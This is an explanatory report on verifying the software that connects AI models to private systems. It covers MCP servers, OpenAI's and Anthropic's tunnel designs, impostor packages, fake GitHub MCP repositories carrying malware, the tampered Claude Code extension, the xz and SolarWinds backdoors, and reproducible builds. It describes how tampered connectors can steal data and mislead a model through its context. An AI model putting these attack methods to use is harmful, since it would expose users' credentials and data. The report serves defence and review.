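# Verifying the software that connects AI models to private systems

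## What a connector is and where it can be tampered with

A connector is a program that a company or person runs so that an artificial intelligence model can read from or act on a private system, such as a customer database, a ticketing system, or the files on a laptop. The model usually runs on the computers of a company that sells access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The private system holds the records and enforces its own rules about who may see them. The connector has a login to the private system and a connection to the model. Anyone who controls the connector can use both, so a company needs reason to trust a connector before installing it.

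These programs now have a common open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI applications use to call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group under the Linux Foundation that both Anthropic and OpenAI back, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP programs. An unknown share of those downloads comes from automated systems, so the figure does not measure how many connectors are in use.

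Here, "connector" means any customer-run program that connects an AI model to a private system. Vendors use the word more narrowly. OpenAI applies it to built-in links with services such as Gmail and Dropbox, which it is phasing out, and Anthropic's "custom connectors" are MCP servers that an administrator has added to Claude.

### What happens when a model calls a tool

An MCP server is a connector that offers tools or data to an AI application over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whether the server runs on a laptop or in a data centre. The protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of a server for a database, which might offer a tool that runs queries and a description of the database's tables. The AI application first requests the list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required input format, and the application passes these to the model. When the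 model requests a tool, the application sends the request to the server, the server runs the query, and the application adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from.

The connector runs every query under its own login, so the model never accesses the database directly. The model then reads the result, so a tampered connector can mislead the model as well as copy the data. OpenAI warns developers that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context. By default, OpenAI's API requires approval before it sends data to an MCP server, though a developer can turn this off. The approval request shows the tool and its arguments, but not what the program does with them.

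### Three forms

The simplest connector runs on the user's laptop. A tutorial from the Model Context Protocol project shows how to set up a server that lets Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, read and change files. The user adds a few lines to a configuration file, specifying the package to run and the folders the server may open. The configuration uses npx, which downloads the package from npm (the public registry of JavaScript packages) and runs it immediately, with an option that approves the installation in advance. Claude Desktop then starts the server each time it launches. The example gives no version number, so a fresh installation uses the registry's current version.

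The tutorial describes two safeguards, the list of folders and a request for the user's approval before each file operation. Neither would stop a tampered server, because the server's own code enforces the folder list and the approvals cover only the actions that Claude requests. The server runs with the user's permissions and, as the tutorial points out, can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists arbitrary command execution among the risks of local servers. It tells applications with one-click installation to show the user the full start command first, and recommends running the server in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to the rest of the machine.

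A remote MCP server runs on a separate machine and typically answers many users over HTTP. Sentry, an error-tracking company, runs one for its customers. A customer who connects to it installs nothing, so they have no artifact to examine (the installed file, such as a binary, package or container image, as opposed to its source code). They are trusting Sentry as a service. Companies also run their own remote servers in front of internal databases. These raise all the same questions as the laptop server and usually give access to more people's data.

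A hosted model ordinarily cannot reach such an internal server. The third form, the tunnel client, makes this possible by connecting outward from the private network. In *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, Kurylenko (2026) sets out OpenAI's objections to the usual solutions: a public address weakens the network's boundary, an outside tunnel provider adds one more vendor to review and trust, and a virtual private network opens far more of the network than a single tool needs. A tunnel client usually carries messages to and from an MCP server without replacing it, so the company has at least two programs to trust.

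### One request through OpenAI's tunnel

Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT which support tickets are still open, and the MCP server for the ticketing system accepts connections only from inside the company. An administrator has already created a tunnel in OpenAI's settings and started OpenAI's tunnel client on an internal machine, giving it the tunnel's identifier, an API key and the server's internal address. OpenAI's *Architecture* sets out the sequence that follows:

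1. The tunnel client sends an HTTPS request for work to OpenAI's tunnel service, which holds the request open until work arrives. Engineers call this long polling.
2. ChatGPT posts its MCP request to an address that OpenAI hosts for this tunnel, and the tunnel service puts it in a queue.
3. The service returns the queued request as its answer to the client's poll.
4. The client forwards the request to the ticketing server, which looks up the tickets and replies.
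5. The client posts the reply to OpenAI in another outbound request, and the service passes it to ChatGPT.

The company's firewall never has to accept a connection from outside. HTTPS protects the messages only between the tunnel client and OpenAI. OpenAI's tunnel service handles them in readable form, which reveals little extra because ChatGPT has to receive the answer anyway. The tunnel client, the ticketing server and any company proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic can also read them.

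The client also holds secrets. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026), the program's public description, describes two keys. The running client uses a runtime key, whose owner needs permission to read and use tunnels. Creating or deleting tunnels from the command line requires an administrator key, which OpenAI tells customers to keep out of the long-running process. The client may also hold private keys for certificates, one to identify itself to OpenAI and another for the MCP server. Other secrets only pass through the client. If the ticketing server requires a login, the client forwards the user's access token with the request.

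Some limits on the tunnel's reach depend on the client's code. One of the client's components, Harpoon, calls private web services that do not use MCP. According to OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, a guide for administrators, callers cannot pick arbitrary hosts, because the customer registers each permitted target and method. The client enforces that list, so an altered client could allow calls that are not on it.

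### One request through Anthropic's tunnels

Anthropic's equivalent was still a research preview in November 2026, with no commitment on uptime or continuity, according to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*. It splits the work between two programs that the customer runs as containers. One is cloudflared, open source software from the network company Cloudflare, which connects out to Cloudflare's network and keeps the connection open. The other is Anthropic's own proxy.

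Anthropic illustrates the path with a documentation server. The administrator gives the proxy a route named "docs" that points to the server's internal address, and the server gets a matching name under the tunnel's domain. When an employee uses the server in Claude, Anthropic sends the request to that name. Cloudflare's servers pass it down the open connection to cloudflared, which hands it to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, looks up the route, checks that the destination lies in a permitted range of private addresses, and forwards it. The reply returns the same way.

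The request is decrypted this late because Anthropic wraps it in a second layer of encryption that runs from its own back end to the proxy. The proxy identifies itself with a certificate from an authority that the customer has set up and registered with Anthropic, and only the customer holds the private keys. According to Anthropic's *Architecture and components*, Cloudflare and cloudflared carry the request only as ciphertext, and it first becomes readable inside the customer's network at the proxy. Cloudflare still receives the address and a fingerprint of the machine that runs cloudflared, the timing and volume of traffic, and the tunnel's subdomain. The customer decides how well to protect traffic beyond the proxy. Anthropic's example uses plain HTTP for the internal address, so in that set-up the contents cross the last stretch of the company's network unencrypted.

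The two containers need different secrets. Cloudflared needs a tunnel token, and the proxy needs the private key for its certificate. Anthropic warns that an attacker with both could impersonate the proxy and read requests, including users' access tokens. The single-machine deployment described in Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* keeps the private keys in one directory, and automated set-up saves the tunnel token there too. On Claude's business plans, set-up needs another key, but the running containers do not use it, and Anthropic tells administrators to revoke it as soon as set-up is complete.

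| Component | Who runs it | Contents of requests and replies | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tunnel service | OpenAI | Readable | Users' access tokens, in transit |
| OpenAI's tunnel client | Customer | Readable | Runtime key; optional certificate keys; users' access tokens, in transit |
| Anthropic's back end | Anthropic | Readable | Users' access tokens, in transit |
| Cloudflare's servers | Cloudflare | Ciphertext, plus connection metadata | No key to the contents |
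| cloudflared | Customer | Ciphertext | Tunnel token |
| Anthropic's proxy | Customer | Readable | Private key of its certificate; users' access tokens, in transit |
| Private MCP server | Customer | Readable | Its login to the system behind it |

In both products, a vendor's program inside the customer's network (OpenAI's tunnel client or Anthropic's proxy) handles everything in readable form. Encrypting data in transit doesn't help if someone has altered that program.

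### OpenAI's case for an open client

OpenAI responds to this worry by publishing the client's source code, according to Kurylenko's June 2026 post. Kurylenko argues that because the client runs next to private servers, customers need a way to check its code, its connection to the outside world and the internal systems it can reach. The source code lets their security reviewers see how the program forwards requests and which settings control its access. OpenAI hosts the tunnel service, Kurylenko writes, but the code inside the customer's environment is "small, reviewable, and under the customer's control".

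OpenAI has released the client under the permissive open source Apache 2.0 licence, with instructions for building it, so a customer who distrusts the ready-made download can compile the program instead. The client's task is narrow enough that reading the code is realistic. With a closed program, customers have only the vendor's description and what they can learn from watching it run.

Reviewers read the connector's source code in a repository, but the internal machine runs a built artifact. OpenAI's guide directs administrators to download that artifact ready-made, from the settings page or the project's latest release. Publishing the source protects the customer only to the extent that the artifact matches the code reviewers read, and several steps between them have to go right for that to happen.

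### From source code to running process

The first place a connector can be tampered with is its source code, the text that programmers write and keep in a repository. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can add a harmful change there. The change is visible in the code, so a careful reader may catch it if they look at the right version and recognise the harm.

Next a build system turns the source into an artifact. For OpenAI's client, a script first generates the files of the local administration page, and then the compiler produces the program. An attacker who controls the build machine can insert code at this stage without changing the repository, so reading the source would not reveal it.

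Someone then releases the artifact by uploading it to a download page or package registry. Uploading requires a publishing credential, the secret or identity that lets someone add a new version to the registry. Anyone who steals the credential can publish, under the project's name, a file that its developers never built.

Engineers tell files apart by their digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 hexadecimal characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single byte gives an entirely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. A reviewer can therefore record the digest of an artifact they have examined and later compute the digest of the copy on a server. If the two match, the files are the same. Anthropic advises customers to pin container images by digest, which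 fixes exactly which image may be installed. But a digest doesn't show whether a file is safe. If it is published on the same page as the download, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software computes the file's digest and signs it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. This protects against an attacker who can replace the download but lacks the private key, though not against one who has stolen the key or who tampered with the build before an honest vendor signed it. Whoever checks the signature also needs the right public key, because an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key. OpenAI publishes its releases with checksums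 (digests, in practice) and build provenance, which is a signed record of how the artifact was built.

During installation, the customer's machine fetches the artifact, and an error at this step makes earlier precautions irrelevant. The MCP project's security guidance describes attackers who put a harmful start command in a configuration that a user then adopts. The machine may then run something other than the official package, even if that package is sound.

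Dependencies are packages written by other people that the program needs. For example, OpenAI's client uses the MCP project's library for the Go programming language. Some dependencies pull in further packages, called transitive dependencies, which the user never chose. An attacker who compromises one small package can reach every program that includes it. The connector's own repository may list only the package's name and version number, so a reviewer who reads only the vendor's code will miss the attack.

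Each update goes through the whole sequence again. An attacker can wait until a customer has reviewed a connector, then publish a harmful new version that an automatic updater installs without review. OpenAI's guide tells administrators to use the address of the latest release in their instructions instead of a specific one. That gets security fixes to customers quickly, but the file an administrator downloads next month may differ from the one the reviewers examined.

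### Questions to answer separately

Each of the following can have a satisfactory answer while the next has a bad one.

1. Does the repository belong to the organisation whose name it carries? A genuine repository can still contain a harmful change.
2. Has a competent person read this version of the source and found it acceptable? The vendor, or an intruder, may have built the artifact from something else.
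3. Does the artifact correspond to that source? Even if it does, the copy on a particular machine may have come from another place.
4. Did the expected party build and sign the file that this machine runs? A vendor can sign, in good faith, a program that includes somebody else's compromised package.
5. Does the reviewer know the exact version of every dependency, and have reason to accept it? That covers today's version only.
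6. Will anyone repeat these checks before the next version runs? If not, the first five answers lapse with the next update.

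## Establishing whose code it is and reading it

The reviewer first checks who published the connector. They go to the publisher's website at its known address, not through a search result, follow the link there to the source repository, and copy the exact package name from the publisher's instructions. A link from an npm package to a well-known company's code doesn't prove that the company published the package, because anyone who uploads a package can fill in the repository field. A link from the company's page to the package is much harder to fake, because an attacker would have to break into the company's site or accounts.

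On npm, a package's name can identify its publisher. A name such as @modelcontextprotocol/server-github starts with a scope, the part between the @ sign and the slash, and only accounts authorised by the scope's owner can publish under it. A name without a scope goes to whoever registers it first.

### Names that anyone can take

In June 2026 somebody registered mcp-server-postgres on npm, a name that resembles that of the official MCP server for the Postgres database but lacks its scope. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, reports in *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) that a script sent the machine's name, the current folder and some software details to an outside server as soon as a user installed the package. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-github (npm)* (2026) records that a companion package, mcp-server-github, did the same to people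 looking for the official GitHub server.

The author called the Postgres package a "canary" for research into this kind of confusion, and it collected little. Amazon's analysts still classed it as an attack, since nobody who installed it had agreed to send anything. In its entry, GitHub goes further and tells users to treat the machine as fully compromised, which Amazon's description of the code doesn't support. But the author could just as easily have collected passwords from users who typed the same command.

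Impostors on GitHub copy whole projects as well as names. The AI security company Straiker found a doctored copy of a connector for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, that installed credential-stealing malware. The attackers built a network of fake accounts to pose as its contributors and got the copy listed in legitimate MCP registries. The contributor list left out the original author, which revealed that the copy was a fake. Island's *AgentBaiting* describes a larger operation with about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as "skills", add-ons that teach an AI agent a task, and these appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues.

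Apiiro, an application-security company, reported a smaller campaign on 26 November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), two of the campaign's repositories posed as MCP servers for the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster and offered to check a trader's points. The user had to find one, copy it from GitHub and configure a coding agent to start it. The source code was public, and the server was malicious from launch. In Apiiro's isolated test, the malware ran before the agent had called any tools, so a prompt to approve tool calls would have come too late.

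One part of the malware stole data. Another replaced any crypto address the user copied with one of the attackers' 23 addresses, which received about $49,900 between February and November. Victims may have lost a different amount, and Apiiro did not say how many there were.

The attackers faked the signs developers use to judge a project. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to come from an account farm. A bot made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes, which kept the projects looking active. One of the campaign's repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might plausibly run. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) counts 36 repositories that were live at the time of the report and 17 that GitHub had removed. Developers who follow links from the publisher's site don't have to rely on any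 of these signals.

### Marketplaces and AI assistants as guides

Many users find connectors in a marketplace, a website that lists MCP servers from many authors. A listing gives little assurance that anyone has reviewed the server. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) attributed several ways of hijacking servers to the lack of a vetted submission process in registries. The security company OX Security then submitted its own malicious server to 11 marketplaces. Its report, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, says that nine accepted the server without review and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The outcome at the remaining marketplace is unclear. GitHub's registry is a curated list, separate from the repositories that anyone can create on GitHub, where Apiiro found the fake exchange servers.

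OX Security also surveyed what marketplaces already list. Its researchers took 15,465 servers from five registries and reduced them to 5,095 distinct hostnames, the internet names at which remote servers answer. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the company's security research team, reports the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026):

- 2.3% of the hostnames, or roughly 117, no longer led to any server. Six of these sat on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive the requests of every agent still configured to use the old server.
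- 0.45%, about 23 hostnames, sent traffic through consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that the servers ran on personal computers.
- 15.6% led to infrastructure outside the United States, including 19 hostnames in China and 18 in Russia.

The expired domains are the most useful finding for a reviewer, because a server can change hands while its listing stays the same. The figures on server location matter to a company with rules about where its data may go, but a foreign address is not a sign of malice, and the survey did not determine whether the servers' code is harmful. OX Security sells security software, and its verdict that the marketplaces have "no guardrails and no review" rests more on the submission test than on these percentages.

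Sometimes an AI assistant picks the connector and the user never sees a marketplace. Island found that assistants searching for a new capability found the malicious repositories without being given a link. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents also install deprecated servers whose names appeared in their training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in them. Those packages are genuine, so a check of the publisher alone would approve them. The reviewer also has to check the publisher's current page to see whether the publisher still maintains the connector.

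### The right name on the wrong file

On 29 October 2026, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, could install a malicious copy of the extension that adds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the editor. The tampered copy had exactly the same name as the real extension. Claude Code is not a connector, but developers install such extensions in much the same way as local MCP servers, and both run on the developer's own machine.

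Cursor's marketplace serves extensions from a cache of copies taken from Open VSX, a public registry. An attacker placed altered copies directly in that cache. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the exposure at about 11 hours and at most 5,000 users. The added code tried to set up a lasting remote login to the user's machine. This failed on most machines because of errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights, but the extension still sent details of the machine to the attacker.

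Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy stored records of coding sessions. The attacker then used credentials in a few of those records to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, where the data included a credential for the cache. Users who trusted Anthropic's extension were therefore also relying on Fireworks, a supplier to the marketplace that most of them had no reason to think about.

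Outside analysts found the alteration within a day. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), the attacker inserted 66 lines at the start of one file and left the rest of the extension unchanged. OpenSourceMalware believed its copy came from Open VSX, but Cursor concluded that Open VSX never held the malware. Cursor's account is more credible because Cursor had access to its own systems and outside forensic experts, and because its conclusion puts the fault in its own marketplace. Cursor's first notice listed one bad version, and a later update listed two. A customer who acted only on the first day's reports might have searched the wrong registry and missed one of the versions. Comparing the installed file's digest with that of the copy on Open VSX would have exposed the tampering straight away.

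### What to look for in the code

Once the reviewer has the right repository, they read the code, starting with whatever runs before anyone uses a tool. The look-alike npm packages ran their malicious code during installation and the fake exchange servers ran theirs at launch, so the tool descriptions would have been the wrong place to start.

The reviewer first lists every address that the program contacts and asks why the job needs it. A server for a ticketing system needs to reach that system, and a tunnel client also needs its vendor's tunnel service. Documentation that mentions a connection doesn't justify it. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) describes three packages on Python's public registry, with 1,600 downloads between them, that gave attackers a remote command line on the user's machine. Their author stated in the README, the project's introductory page,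 that the server runs system commands and connects automatically to a specific address. Korolevski, a researcher at the software company JFrog, suspects that the author disclosed this to make it look innocent. A reviewer who checked only whether the code matched its documentation would have approved the package.

Reviewers should check the commands that a connector can run just as carefully. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* criticises the official MCP libraries for letting configuration settings start programs. If an application lets outsiders influence those settings, they can run commands on its machine. OX Security asked Anthropic to change the design, but Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for filtering input. Whichever company is right, each developer now has to do the filtering, so a reviewer must find out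 where the text of every command comes from and who can change it.

Next the reviewer compares the secrets the code reads with the secrets it needs. A database server needs its database login but has no reason to open browser profiles, password managers or crypto wallets, all of which the malware in the fake exchange servers searched. The reviewer also has to trace the secrets the code does need through the program, since a connector that writes access tokens to a log file exposes them to everyone who can read the log.

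Finally, a program that downloads and runs more code can change after the review. The fake exchange servers fetched their main payload in encrypted form after launch, so a reader would have found the code that fetched it but not the malware itself. ThreatRoundup advises treating large binary files in a Python project as a warning sign because people can't read them. Honest connectors also update themselves, and postmark-mcp, an email connector, had several clean releases before its author added harmful code.

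Reading the code helps least with remote servers because, as Siman Tov Bustan points out, the operator can run code entirely different from what is in the public repository.

### AI models as reviewers

Few companies can spare an engineer to read every connector that an employee wants, and AI models now do some of this work. VirusTotal (2025), Google's malware-scanning service, collected 17,845 GitHub projects that looked like MCP servers and had a Gemini model review each project's code as a whole. The model flagged 1,408, about 8%, as apparently malicious. Some of those were demonstrations of attacks, which contain the same code as real attacks but were not meant to be used on a victim.

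Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* looked instead for flaws that honest programmers leave by mistake, in more than 19,000 MCP server repositories. The security company's first AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second agent removed those that were obviously made up, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287 and gave it to an agent built on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. That agent upheld 438, which people then reviewed by hand. Trend Micro put the share of AI-identified flaws that attackers could exploit at 4.1%.

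At that rate a single AI reader produces far more warnings than a small team can follow up, though a sequence of readers cheaply removes most of the noise. Both projects used 2025 models, which stronger ones have since replaced. Neither count of warnings includes the bad servers that the models passed as clean, and the number of those matters more to a customer about to install one. An AI review can quickly find the parts of a connector that need a person's attention. A clean result is weaker evidence, particularly when the code's author expects an AI model to read it.

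### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker compromised xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. The project's identity was never in doubt. One volunteer had maintained it, largely alone, for many years. In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which later looked like part of the same operation, complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed for more help. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish releases, and in February and March 2024 released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor. On affected systems it would have let anyone with a particular key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines.

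Every check of identity would have passed. The repository was the real one, and an authorised maintainer had published the releases and signed them.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the Postgres database, found the backdoor and reported it on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He had noticed, without auditing xz, that SSH logins were using too much processor time on test machines running a development version of Debian Linux, and that a memory-checking tool was giving odd errors. Logins took about 0.8 seconds, up from about 0.3. Freund traced the delay to the xz library and then to its release files.

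The public repository held most of the harmful code, disguised as test data. A small piece that activated it during the build appeared only in the release archives, the bundled source files that Linux distributions download and compile. Someone could have read every line of ordinary code in the repository without seeing that piece.

On the day the backdoor was disclosed, Red Hat warned users of the development versions of its Fedora Linux, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised people to return to an older version of xz. The backdoor had reached mainly test and development releases, and the stable versions that most servers run did not include it. But its discovery depended on one engineer who noticed a half-second delay and kept looking for the cause.

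### What public source gives a customer

The classic argument for publishing source code is Eric Raymond's maxim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Supporters add that public code makes problems faster to diagnose and lets outsiders rebuild a program themselves. Critics reply that few people read the code, and that nothing shows the file customers install was built from it.

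In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022), Nasif Imtiaz and Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University measured how much of the changed code in package updates a second person had reviewed before release. They took the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public registries, including npm and PyPI, and examined each package's latest ten updates. About half of the updates had received only partial review, and 9% of the packages had full review for every update examined. An obscure connector is unlikely to do better than these widely used packages.

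Imtiaz and Williams also found that about a fifth of the updates contained at least one file missing from the source repository. Many such files are legitimate, such as those a tool generates during the build. Because legitimate releases often differ from their repositories, a difference alone attracts little attention, which helps explain why nobody questioned the extra piece in the xz archives.

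The record on diagnosis is better. Freund could trace a slow login to its cause because the repository, its history and the release archives were all public, and other people could confirm the finding within hours. In the Cursor case, though, OpenSourceMalware isolated the 66 added lines by comparing the bad extension with a good copy. This required only a trustworthy original and readable code, which a vendor can supply without opening its repository.

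Outside audits have had mixed results. OX Security's work on the MCP libraries led to more than 30 private reports to developers and at least ten published vulnerabilities. Three of the ten products in its published table had a patch at the time. Readers can find a flaw in public code, but the maintainer still has to fix it, or the customer needs the skill to do so.

The value of a connector's published source code depends on who has read it. The xz attacker exploited a tired volunteer maintainer who needed help. A vendor whose own employees approve every change is less vulnerable to that kind of attack, but its dependencies may include many projects like xz. A customer can ask the vendor which outside reviewers have examined the connector, which version they read and where they published the results. Without those answers, the customer knows only that the code could be reviewed, not that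 anyone has done it.

Customers can always review the code themselves, though, and a company that installs only a few programs as narrow as OpenAI's tunnel client can read them all. With public source, customers can also build the program and compare the result with the vendor's download, which addresses the critics' complaint that nothing connects the published source to the download.

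## Rebuilding the program and comparing it with the release

In 2019 attackers broke into the build system of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors large computer networks. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They inserted a backdoor while the build system was compiling Orion, without changing the source code repository. SolarWinds signed the compromised software with its own key and sent it out in ordinary updates between March and June 2020. The company told regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one of these updates. The attackers then spied on a much smaller group, which US officials put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

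FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, found the backdoor in December 2020 after noticing an unfamiliar device registered to an employee's account and tracing the intrusion to Orion. A second build of the same source on a separate machine would have exposed the backdoor by producing a different file, whereas reading the source or checking the signature would not have. Only SolarWinds could have run that build, because it didn't publish Orion's source.

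Attackers have since used the same approach on AI software. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes how, in 2024, they hijacked the automated release process of ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the files on PyPI.

### How to rebuild and compare

The check depends on a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who builds the same source in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical artifact.

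1. Obtain the exact source revision behind the release. Git, the system most projects use to track their code, gives each revision (or commit) an identifier computed from its contents. A version label such as v1.4 is less reliable, because a maintainer can later attach the label to a different commit.
2. Recreate the build environment, with the same compiler, the same version of every dependency and the same build options.
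3. Build the program on a machine that the vendor doesn't control.
4. Compute the digest of the result and compare it with the digest of the vendor's artifact.
5. If the digests differ, find out which parts of the files differ and why.

If the digests match, whatever the reviewer learned from the source also applies to the vendor's file. An attacker who tampered with the vendor's build machine would have had to make the same change on the reviewer's machine. One published rebuild can also serve every customer whose copy has the same digest.

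A company that only wants to avoid relying on the vendor's build system can skip the comparison and install the copy it compiled itself. This protects it from an attack like the one on SolarWinds, even if its copy differs from the vendor's. It then has to compile every update and secure its own build machine.

In practice, much of the trouble is finding the commit a release was built from. In work that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in July, Yan Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied 2,984 popular Python packages. Version labels appeared to lead to the right commit for 85% of them. For the rest, reviewers would have had to search more than 10 million commits. The researchers' tool, which compares file contents instead of labels, cut that number to under 65,000.

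A rebuild can also succeed on the wrong commit. Dietrich and White used two tools to try to rebuild version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python library for testing. One tool took the commit from a signed record of the release, but that was the commit that started the release process, and a later commit had updated the version number. The tool therefore built version 1.5.1 without reporting an error. A reviewer who checked only that the build finished would have compared the wrong program with the release. The tool's developers have since fixed the fault.

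### Why honest builds differ

Most differences between two builds of the same source are harmless. Many build tools write the current time into their output, and archive formats store when each file last changed. A packaging tool may add files in whatever order the disk lists them. Compilers often record the folder they ran in, so builds under different usernames differ. A newer compiler may translate the same source into different machine code.

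Some causes of differences between builds are harder to spot. The developers of GNOME Clocks, a Linux clock application, found that their new version no longer built reproducibly because the program that made its alarm sounds gave each sound file a new serial number. They fixed it by switching to another audio program. The usual remedies are to set one fixed date for the whole build, sort files before packing them, and strip folder names from the output.

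In *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) argue against ignoring a difference of a few bytes, because a single changed bit can be enough to enable an attack. They conclude that a mismatch leaves the link between source and program unproven, whatever caused it. So the reviewer has to examine the difference. Diffoscope, a tool from the Reproducible Builds project, unpacks two artifacts layer by layer and lists where they differ. An extra function in the program is harder to explain than a different date in a text file.

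The cost of that examination depends on how often honest builds differ, and this varies enormously between one kind of software and another.

### Debian and other distributions

Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, has worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade. On 9 May 2026 it made reproducibility a requirement, which *bits from the release team* (2026) announced the next day. Debian's software now blocks new packages from entering "testing", the staging area for the next stable release, unless they are reproducible. It also holds back updates that make an existing package non-reproducible. Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, added in a follow-up that maintainers may request exceptions. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that the rule doesn't affect the current stable release. The next one, Debian 14 ("forky"), should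 arrive in mid-2027.

*In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) reports that when the rule took effect, 23,731 of forky's architecture-independent packages reproduced and 414 did not, a success rate of 98.29%. These packages run on any type of processor and consist largely of scripts, data and documentation. Borisov gives almost the same count, 23,728, for "all architectures". This looks like a misreading, because "all" is Debian's label for the architecture-independent group. The success rate therefore doesn't cover compiled programs, which include most of what people think of as software.

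The Reproducible Builds project builds each Debian package twice, deliberately changing conditions such as the date and the build folder. In June 2026, it tested forky, the Debian release then in development, and 36,485 of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs (95.4%) came out identical. Another 3.3% built but differed, and 0.9% failed to build.

Gevers calls this a stress test and distinguishes it from Debian's own check, which tries to recreate the files that users install, using a record of the exact tools and versions made during the original build. He argues that Debian's check tests what users care about, though some developers regard it as the easy test. He is right in the case of a customer deciding whether to trust one particular file. The stress test is more useful to developers because it finds the hidden causes of variation.

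Other collections have also reached high rates. SUSE made reproducible builds an official goal for version 16 of its enterprise Linux, and by July 2025 only 9 of 3,319 source packages still had significant problems, according to Reproducible Builds (2025). Julien Malka and colleagues found that Nix, a package system that describes the inputs of every build precisely, reached 93% in 2024. Its rate was much lower in its early years, so a fixed environment wasn't enough, and developers also had to remove dates and similar variations one by one. Each project controls the build of its whole collection and can change a package that doesn't build reproducibly.

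Releases also become harder to reproduce as they age. F-Droid, a store for open source Android apps, rebuilds the apps it distributes. Denise Nanni and colleagues took 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already reproduced and tried again, some of them years later. They built 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies accounted for 76% of the failures, typically because they were no longer available. A customer who may want to verify a connector next year is better off rebuilding it on release, or at least saving copies of its dependencies.

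### Containers and Go

Many connectors ship as container images, which have a poor record of reproducibility. Oreofe Solarin of Case Western Reserve University tested 2,000 GitHub projects that contained a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those, about 30 projects, produced an identical one on a second build. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February that changing only the build settings raised the share to about 21%. The remaining 79% would have needed changes to their Dockerfiles.

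Vendors can do much better if they plan for it. The developers of DevGuard, a security tool, build its images with Nix on two unrelated systems, GitHub's and one run for the German government, and then compare the digests. To tamper with a build without causing a mismatch, an attacker would have to compromise both systems in the same way.

OpenAI wrote its tunnel client in Go, one of the easier programming languages for rebuilding a program and comparing it with the release. Since Go 1.21, released in August 2023, anyone can compile the Go compiler and its standard tools from source and get files identical to those the Go team distributes, except for the signatures added for macOS. The result doesn't depend on the operating system, folder or older Go compiler used for the build. The Go team also repeats these builds and publishes the results.

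That makes the compiler predictable, but a program written in Go can still vary between builds. The compiler records the path of the source folder unless the developer sets an option to remove it. A program that includes C code also depends on a C compiler. Developers often insert a build date or version text, and they may generate some files before compilation starts. Debian's reviewers found that Cobra, a popular Go library for command-line programs, puts the build date into the manual pages it generates. The administration page in OpenAI's client also uses generated files, and any variation in them would change the finished program.

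### Python packages

Packages on PyPI, from which people install many MCP servers, are much harder to check than Debian's. Authors build them on their own machines or with an automated service, using whatever tools they prefer, and upload the result. Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python has no defined way of performing a reproducible build. Cannon thinks Python could add one without extra work for the people who upload packages, which would remove the main reason for not making builds reproducible.

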